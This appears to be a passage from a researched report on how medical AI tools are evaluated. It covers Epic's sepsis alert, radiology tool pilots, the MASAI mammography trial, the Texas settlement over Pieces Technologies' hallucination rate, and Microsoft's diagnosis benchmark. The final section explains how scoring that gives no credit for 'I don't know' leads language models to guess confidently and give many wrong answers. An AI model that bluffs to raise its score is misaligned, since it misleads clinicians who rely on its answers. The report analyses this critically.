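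Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Models also have less information early in a stay, and Kamran and colleagues checked the effect of this by building a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Between the second row's cut-off and the strictest one, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have happened without any leakage. The method may also be a little harsh, because many patients without sepsis had far longer to reach a high score by chance. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours of admission, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours. Both points suggest that predicting sepsis before doctors suspect it is hard for any model, though they do not make the early alerts useful.

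The university's announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), treated an AUROC as a success rate when it said the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". A later commentary critical of the model, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, repeats the mistake, reporting that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. The model actually flagged 79 percent of sepsis patients, including those it flagged after their doctors had begun treatment.

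### When sepsis starts and who has it

No laboratory test can confirm whether a patient has sepsis, so every evaluation of the alert depends on how sepsis is defined. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the model's score crosses the alert threshold at 1 p.m., and the patient meets clinical criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m. An evaluation that dates the onset to 3 p.m. counts the alert as a success with two hours' warning, while one that dates it to the doctor's order counts a miss because the alert came an hour later. If the hospital later bills for pneumonia rather than sepsis and the evaluation relies on billing codes, the same alert counts as a false positive.

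Epic originally identified sepsis cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had in effect trained the model to find the cases doctors noticed, at the moment they noticed them. A test using these labels would tend to leave out cases that nobody recognised, so missing them would not lower the model's score. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Results from another hospital fit this explanation. Dutta and colleagues note that Cull and colleagues, who used billing codes, found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model, compared with 0.63 at Michigan. The patients differed too, so the definition may account for only part of the gap.

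Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by applying three definitions to the same patients. They ran Epic's second version of the model without showing its scores to clinicians during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The precision and warning times below are for thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision | Median warning |
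|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The number of sepsis cases more than doubles from one definition to another. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but a larger share of alerts is correct under Sepsis-3, mainly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as having sepsis. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same software, depending on the definition.

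Two of these definitions, Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, also require that doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a patient's sepsis and the patient never received both, the patient counts as not having had it. If the model flagged that patient, the evaluation would count the alert as a false positive, although it is the alert a hospital would most want.

The official onset may also come later than doctors would like to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. By that standard, a model that warns 3.4 hours before onset would be more than three hours late. Reading a short case description is easier than noticing one patient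 on a busy ward, so the survey probably overstates how early doctors act in practice.

### Epic's replies and the second version

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. It said doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher one. But Kamran and colleagues point out that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold the alert already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more. It also could not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

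The company's other argument, that hospitals must tune the model before using it, was stronger. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so one fixed formula was unlikely to suit every hospital.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Epic also addressed two of the critics' main complaints. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, and STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that it began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

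The revised model is clearly better than the original. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems that had trained it on their own patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. The results were consistent with Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the revised model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The table shows each system's results with the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases.

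| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision | False positives for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 4.0 |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but its staff would see more false alarms for each real case than staff in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

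These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour with no blood count available, because the new version is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and a hospital there would have no dependable warning for them.

An alert can also raise its own measured accuracy. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. The silent test at Mass General Brigham, where no clinician saw the scores, gave a similar AUROC of 0.89. There, too, the model mostly did as well before treatment as after it, except under Sepsis-3, where the AUROC fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test.

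As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue happens when staff receive so many alarms, most of them false, that they stop paying attention. An AUROC does not measure it, because the calculation sets no alert threshold and so produces no alerts to count. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Epic model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups.

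In the 2021 test, the Epic model raised seven false alarms for each real case, assuming staff checked each patient only once, at the first alert. That rate may be acceptable, since some surgeons accept nine unnecessary ovarian operations for each necessary one, and a bedside check does far less harm than an operation. But the model recalculates its score many times a day. According to Healthcare Innovation, if staff reassessed patients whenever the score was above the threshold, they would need 109 reassessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

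Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the new version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system. The usual method, which takes the highest score for each patient, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. The usual method gives better results partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner and so have less time to set off a false alarm.

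Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients, which may explain part of the drop. At the four health systems that had done so, Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. They found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, but still 21 to 35 alerts for every case caught in that time.

Hospitals can mute further alerts for a patient after the first one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an alert too early to count, and the mute then suppressed the later ones. This calculation may understate the benefit of muting, since a nurse who responded to the early alert would already be watching the patient. Still, it shows that a hospital's alert settings can affect a model's measured performance as much as the model itself does.

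There is some direct evidence that staff ignore the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as much as to the model. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many trainee doctors considered sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, some hospitals turned off the original Epic alert.

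Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that a model flags, whether or not anyone responds to the alerts. If staff responded to a random 13 percent of alerts, a model that flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases would lead to a response in about 8 percent of cases. Staff probably choose better than that, but a hospital that knows only the sensitivity can't tell how many of the flagged patients get a response.

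### Alerts judged by what happened to patients

Epic has also defended its model by citing patient outcomes. In 2021 it pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in sepsis mortality. Cull and colleagues later compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 percent lower after the change. Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the alert may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. For example, if 200 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, and staff then also diagnose 400 milder cases, 10 of them fatal, the death rate falls from 20 to 15 percent without the alert saving anyone.

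The best-known favourable evidence concerns a different product, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed and Bayesian Health now sells. Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays. A companion study by Henry and colleagues examined why clinicians adopted the alerts and how the alerts affected the timing of treatment.

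These studies measured staff responses and patient outcomes, so an alert that everyone ignored would have done badly however well it ranked patients. That makes the studies more useful to a hospital than an AUROC. But nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards or when the illness is easier to treat, and statistical adjustment may not remove these differences. The main comparison was also between fast and slow responses to TREWS, not between hospitals with and without it.

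The commentary that reported the 13 percent figure credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. TREWS may also predict better, since Wong and colleagues note that its published performance is generally higher than the new Epic version's. Their study was not designed to measure deaths, so it remains unknown whether the new version saves lives.

On April 30, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the Bayesian Health device for sale. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2026) found the device "substantially equivalent" to devices already legally on the market, which is not a finding that it prevents deaths. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare had approved an additional payment for the device. According to CIDRAP, company officials call it the first FDA-cleared AI device that detects sepsis before clinicians suspect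 it. Epic's original model failed to do this in the Michigan data.

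## Radiology tools tested by hospitals and by a screening trial

Outside researchers found most of the Epic alert's weaknesses after hospitals had installed it. In radiology, two groups examined the accuracy figures more closely before adopting AI widely. Managers at an American hospital tested five tools for reading medical images and came to question the labels on which the tools' scores were based. Swedish researchers tested AI in breast screening on more than 100,000 women and counted the cancers found after a clear result.

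### Five tools at one hospital

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers from January to November 2019 at a large hospital they call Urbanside. The managers were doctors, and most still read scans themselves. The researchers observed 31 of their meetings about AI tools and conducted 22 interviews.

The managers first looked for a high AUROC, a measure that radiologists have used for decades to compare scanners and software. They chose five tools that scored well, then asked who had supplied the right answers, or labels, for the developers' tests. One manager said she would have more trust in a tool for estimating children's bone age if paediatric radiologists had labelled its x-rays than if college students had. Once satisfied, the managers tested each tool on the hospital's own cases, labelled by the hospital's experts.

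| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels | Went further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Yes |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Yes |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Four radiologists | Two senior chest radiologists | Yes |
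| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | One breast radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Unclear |

The brain tool's score measures how well its outlines matched the experts', and the other tools' scores are AUROCs. Every tool did worse in its pilot than the managers had expected. When the managers projected the brain tool's outlines onto a screen, one said it took "half the scalp with it" and missed the important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues give no scores for the pilots, so the size of each shortfall is unknown.

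### Doubts about the labels

The managers looked for faults in the tools and then in their own labels. "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" one asked, then said they didn't know. The term ground truth has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites. Another paper titled *Position*, which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, quotes a definition from that field as a measurement made on the ground, as opposed to an interpretation of data collected from a distance. By that definition, a radiologist's opinion of an x-ray isn't ground truth, because it is an interpretation of the same image the software analyzes. A biopsy comes closer to ground truth, but most patients never have one.

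Labels based on opinion can make a tool's accuracy score too low or too high. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that diagnostic errors affect 10 to 20 percent of cases. Suppose a radiologist labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A tool that was right about every scan would score 90 percent against those labels, while a tool that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100 percent.

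For some tasks, experts don't agree on the right answer. Radiologists use several methods to outline brain tumours, and these give different results. The managers argued at length over one of their own labels. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an x-ray of a child's hand with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist can give different answers for the same x-ray on different days.

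The hospital's managers changed what counted as an error for the chest x-ray tool, which sorts x-rays into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read urgent ones first. They relabelled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from abnormal to normal, which changed how many patients moved up the queue. A flag for an enlarged heart that was correct under the developers' labels would now count as a false positive. The change was sensible if those patients could wait.

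The mammogram tool's developers reported an AUROC 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. The managers discovered that the radiologists in the developers' study had judged each mammogram without seeing the patient's earlier images. The developers wanted people and software to work from the same information, but this put the radiologists at an unusual disadvantage. Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones is so basic that radiologists regard skipping it as malpractice.

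The researchers' publications differ on how these radiologists' judgements were used. A table in the 2021 paper lists biopsy results as the tool's labels. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), describes what appears to be the same tool, but with labels supplied by a panel of radiologists. The radiologists lacked information they would normally have. If the labels came from biopsies, this made the comparison with people unfair but did not affect the tool's score of 0.93. If the panel supplied them, that score measures only how well the tool agreed with doctors who were missing this information.

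### What the managers decided

Three of the tools moved towards adoption. The managers thought their existing methods for measuring brain tumours and bone age were so unreliable that even an imperfect tool might improve on them. They accepted the chest tool because a radiologist would still read every x-ray, so a false positive would only change the order in which the x-rays were read. One manager was happy for the tool to be wrong sometimes as long as it did not miss urgent cases, a preference that an AUROC cannot reflect.

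The managers could not tell whether either breast tool would help. The ultrasound tool also took extra time, because doctors had to draw a box around each lesion in two views. According to the 2023 article, the managers decided to design a new mammogram tool with the hospital's data scientists, using better labels.

It is a little worrying that two of the three tools that went ahead were those whose mistakes are hardest to prove. A biopsy or several years of follow-up can show who was right about a breast lesion, but little further testing could settle a dispute about bone age or the edge of a brain tumour. The hospital can defend trying a consistent tool where experts disagree, but it may never find out whether it made the right choice.

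The pilots of the breast tools also had a weakness, because the hospital judged the tools mostly against one radiologist's opinion, while the developers had mainly used biopsies or later diagnoses. The hospital would have counted a tool as wrong when it correctly contradicted that radiologist, which may explain some of the disappointing results. One manager said that the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others.

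The study covered one department and five tools, in a year when many such products were new. The department also had the staff to run pilots and argue about them, which many hospitals don't. The researchers conclude that these tools learn experts' answers (know-what) but not the working habits that help experts cope with uncertainty (know-how). That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from the accounts of radiologists, who have a professional interest in believing it. The study did not follow patients, so it can't show that the managers' scrutiny improved anyone's care.

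Other hospitals may learn more from the order in which the managers asked their questions. The managers were satisfied with a high AUROC and well-qualified labellers, and asked how the labellers had worked only after the pilots went badly. Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask this at the start, compare the answer with the best standard in the profession, and treat a vendor's reluctance to discuss it as a warning.

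### The MASAI trial

One of the Urbanside managers complained that it takes at least a year to find out whether a breast cancer tool has missed something. The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), allowed two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and analysed all but 19.

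In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University, which ran the trial, says the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested people and software together, as Bo recommends for weapons.

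The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
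| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers, and the false positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. Accuracy in the strict sense was almost the same, at about 98.4 percent with AI and 98.3 percent without. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The triage rule accounts for most of that reduction. If a tenth of the women scored 10, every 100 women would need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer.

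The benefit was less certain in the trial's interim analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was just short of statistical significance, so the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not got worse.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

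A detection rate can't measure missed cancers, because doctors rarely investigate a woman whose mammogram looked clear. If she does have cancer, it is usually found after she notices a symptom or at her next screening. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screenings an interval cancer. The trial's count of interval cancers also included those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

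Interval cancers are a useful check because they do not depend on a second opinion about the same image. They were particularly important in this trial because most women in the AI group had only one radiologist reading their mammograms. If the program had helped radiologists find more cancers among women with a score of 10 but they had missed more among everyone else, the detection rate might still have risen, and the extra misses would tend to show up later as interval cancers. These cancers also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls their rate a key indicator of screening quality.

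About 30 percent of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and some of these are not radiologists' mistakes because they grew after the screening or were invisible on a mammogram. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, false negatives and an intermediate group with minimal signs. Counting interval cancers can also understate radiologists' mistakes, because a slow-growing cancer that they miss may cause no symptoms for more than two years.

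The rates in MASAI correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That is 12 percent fewer with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time.

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and the result was narrowly within that limit. This is a good result for a method that needs little more than half the reading, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

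The MASAI trial was designed to look beyond detection rates, but it also produced a headline figure, a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, and most of the accounts cited here left out the uncertainty. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the program, announced a "12% reduction" in the title of *MASAI RCT* (2026), and AusDoc's title makes the same claim. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, wrote of "significant decreases". The European expert panel also quoted the 12 percent but noted that it was not statistically significant.

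### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Finding more cancers does not always benefit women, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry with no benefit. A screening trial records it as a true positive. A biopsy doesn't reveal the overdiagnosis, because it shows that the cells are cancerous but not whether the cancer would ever have caused symptoms. Even the standard that the Urbanside managers wanted would therefore count an overdiagnosed cancer as a success.

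The trial's sensitivity figure has the same problem, because it would rise by the same amount even if every extra cancer found with AI were harmless. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 265 without. If each group had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 74 to about 79 percent, which is most of the reported improvement.

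AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, and about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 64 or so would probably have turned up at the next screening or later, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Chance also affects both counts.

The trialists reply that sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers. In-situ cancers are still confined to the place where they began, and many never spread, so they are a particular worry for overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than about two centimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The European panel notes that most of the extra cancers found at screening were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign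 of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

This is good evidence against the suspicion that the program mainly finds harmless in-situ cancers. It is weaker evidence against overdiagnosis of invasive cancers, because a small tumour that has not spread could be a dangerous cancer caught early or a slow one that would never have caused harm. The interval cancers are better evidence, since a drop in aggressive ones would mean that screening had caught some of them in time. But the numbers are small, and if AI had no effect, a split of 102 cancers at least as uneven as 43 and 59 would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

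If radiologists find correspondingly fewer cancers among women from the AI group in the next round of screening, the extra cancers found with AI were probably caught early. If they don't, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

### Time, numbers and new versions

MASAI took nearly five years from first enrolment to final publication. It enrolled more than 100,000 women, about 175 of whom had interval cancers. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a 12 percent reduction from the Swedish interval cancer rate.

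A larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes it as a £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years. British women have a mammogram every three years, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. Researchers will therefore have to wait longer than in Sweden for a full count of interval cancers, and more of these cancers will have time to appear. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

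The results of even a large trial apply most directly to the conditions it tested. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises the MASAI trial but notes that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not assess cost-effectiveness.

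The software also changes. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and ScreenPoint Medical now promotes the results under the name Transpara Detection. A newer version may well read mammograms better. But if an update gave fewer women a score of 10, fewer would have a second radiologist check their mammograms, and the trial's figures for workload and missed cancers might no longer apply. When Lebovitz and colleagues did their study, American regulators approved only a frozen version of each tool and required a new approval for every change. That rule kept the tool in use identical to the approved one, but it also delayed improvements.

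Hospitals can check an update faster by running it on stored mammograms from women whose later health they know, as Lång and colleagues did with their 429 cases. Hospitals would need to include women who stayed healthy to measure false positives. Such a test can show whether the new version misses cancers that the old one marked, but not whether radiologists would act on the marks.

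## Hallucination rates and diagnosis scores for medical language models

The program in the Swedish screening trial gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, but language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write free text. A one-page summary of a patient's record can contain dozens of true, false and misleading statements, so someone has to decide what to count before calculating an error rate. Developers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. In 2024, one company's claim about how rarely its software produced hallucinations drew the attention of the Texas attorney general.

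### "Severe" errors in patient summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. Accounts of the case do not explain how Pieces defined "severe", who checked the summaries, or whether the rate was per 100,000 summaries, sentences or something else.

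Any of these choices could change the rate greatly. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 summaries of 40 statements each, with at most one error per summary. The numbers below are invented.

| What counts as an error | Errors per 100,000 summaries | Errors per 100,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 3,000 | 75 |
| One that could change treatment | 150 | 3.75 |
| One that could kill or permanently harm the patient | 5 | 0.125 |

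The software makes a mistake in 3 percent of its summaries. Its error rate is below 1 per 100,000 statements only under the narrowest definition of error.

The measured error rate also depends on the reviewers, because a plausible false statement looks true until somebody checks it against the patient's record. If the reviewers noticed only a quarter of the errors that could change treatment, the middle row would also fall below 1 per 100,000 statements.

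A rate this low is also hard to verify. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 items to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If each item was a summary that took five minutes to compare with the record, that would take 25,000 hours. Software could check faster, but the measured rate would then depend on how well the software recognises severe errors.

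Grading errors by severity is still a good idea, because a plain error rate counts a misspelled street name the same as a wrong drug dose. The problem with Pieces' figure is that hospitals saw the rate for the worst errors but not for the rest.

### The Texas settlement

The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. According to the press release, at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patients' data in real time. State investigators found that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The state alleged that the company's claims may have broken its law against deceptive trade practices.

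Pieces denied any violation. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate", and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on whether the rate was accurate. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Pieces paid nothing but accepted five years of obligations.

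If Pieces advertises a metric for its products, its main obligation under the agreement is to disclose what the metric means and how the company calculates it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. The agreement also defines a hallucination broadly, as output that is incorrect or misleading. A summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy may contain no false statement, but it could well count as misleading.

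Pieces could meet this duty and still advertise the same rate, as long as it stated a narrow definition of "severe" and the figure was correct. But a hospital manager who read the definition would know which errors it left out and could ask how often those occurred.

### Microsoft's score on published cases

Other developers advertise how often their systems reach the right diagnosis. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85.5 percent of a set of difficult cases, while experienced physicians correctly diagnosed about 20 percent. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of puzzling cases to teach doctors.

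In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of these accounts into stepwise exercises. The diagnostician first saw two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price. A language model that had read the whole case supplied the answers and invented plausible results for tests that the published account did not mention. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counted as correct. A diagnosis could score 4 if it lacked a detail that would leave treatment largely unchanged.

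This is a more demanding test than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to work out what to ask. The marking also seems sound. When physicians marked 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with the model's marks on five, and four of those marks were too strict.

The comparison with physicians is weaker. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. They could not use language models, nor could they use search engines, because the published answers were online. The researchers acknowledge that doctors can normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer a difficult patient to a specialist. In this exercise, a case that a family doctor would sensibly have referred counted as a wrong diagnosis.

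Two other differences probably did not make the comparison unfair to the doctors. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the 85.5 percent covers all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO ordered about $7,200 of tests per case, against the doctors' $3,000, but a version that spent only $2,400 still scored 80 percent. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from o3, the OpenAI model it ran on, which scored 78.6 percent by itself, though with more expensive tests.

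Every patient in the exercise was ill, which is the score's main limitation for anyone buying such a system. The researchers say they could not measure a false positive rate because no patient was healthy or had a harmless complaint. They also say they don't know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions. As in the screening example, the false positive rate matters most where the disease is rare. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 people who see a doctor about tiredness have a serious disease, and the system finds 85.5 percent of them. The system could get the same score on the published cases with a false positive rate of 5 percent or 0.5 percent, but about 8 percent of its serious diagnoses would be right at the higher rate and nearly half at the lower one.

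### Credit for guessing

Microsoft's exercise, like most tests of language models, gave no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is one reason the models produce such confident falsehoods.

The first part of their argument concerns initial training, when a language model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. The researchers show mathematically that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong right after this training.

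Developers could teach the model to admit ignorance when they then refine it. But if a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

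OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
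| Points per 100 questions if each wrong answer costs one point | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer erases its lead. A wrong answer to a doctor's question about a drug interaction surely deserves a larger penalty than that.

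Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in their instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent confident would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, if it answered, so it should decline. At 95 percent confidence, its expected score would be half a point, so it should answer. The scoring rule uses the same reasoning as the surgeons' nine-to-one standard for ovarian operations and states the weights in the test.

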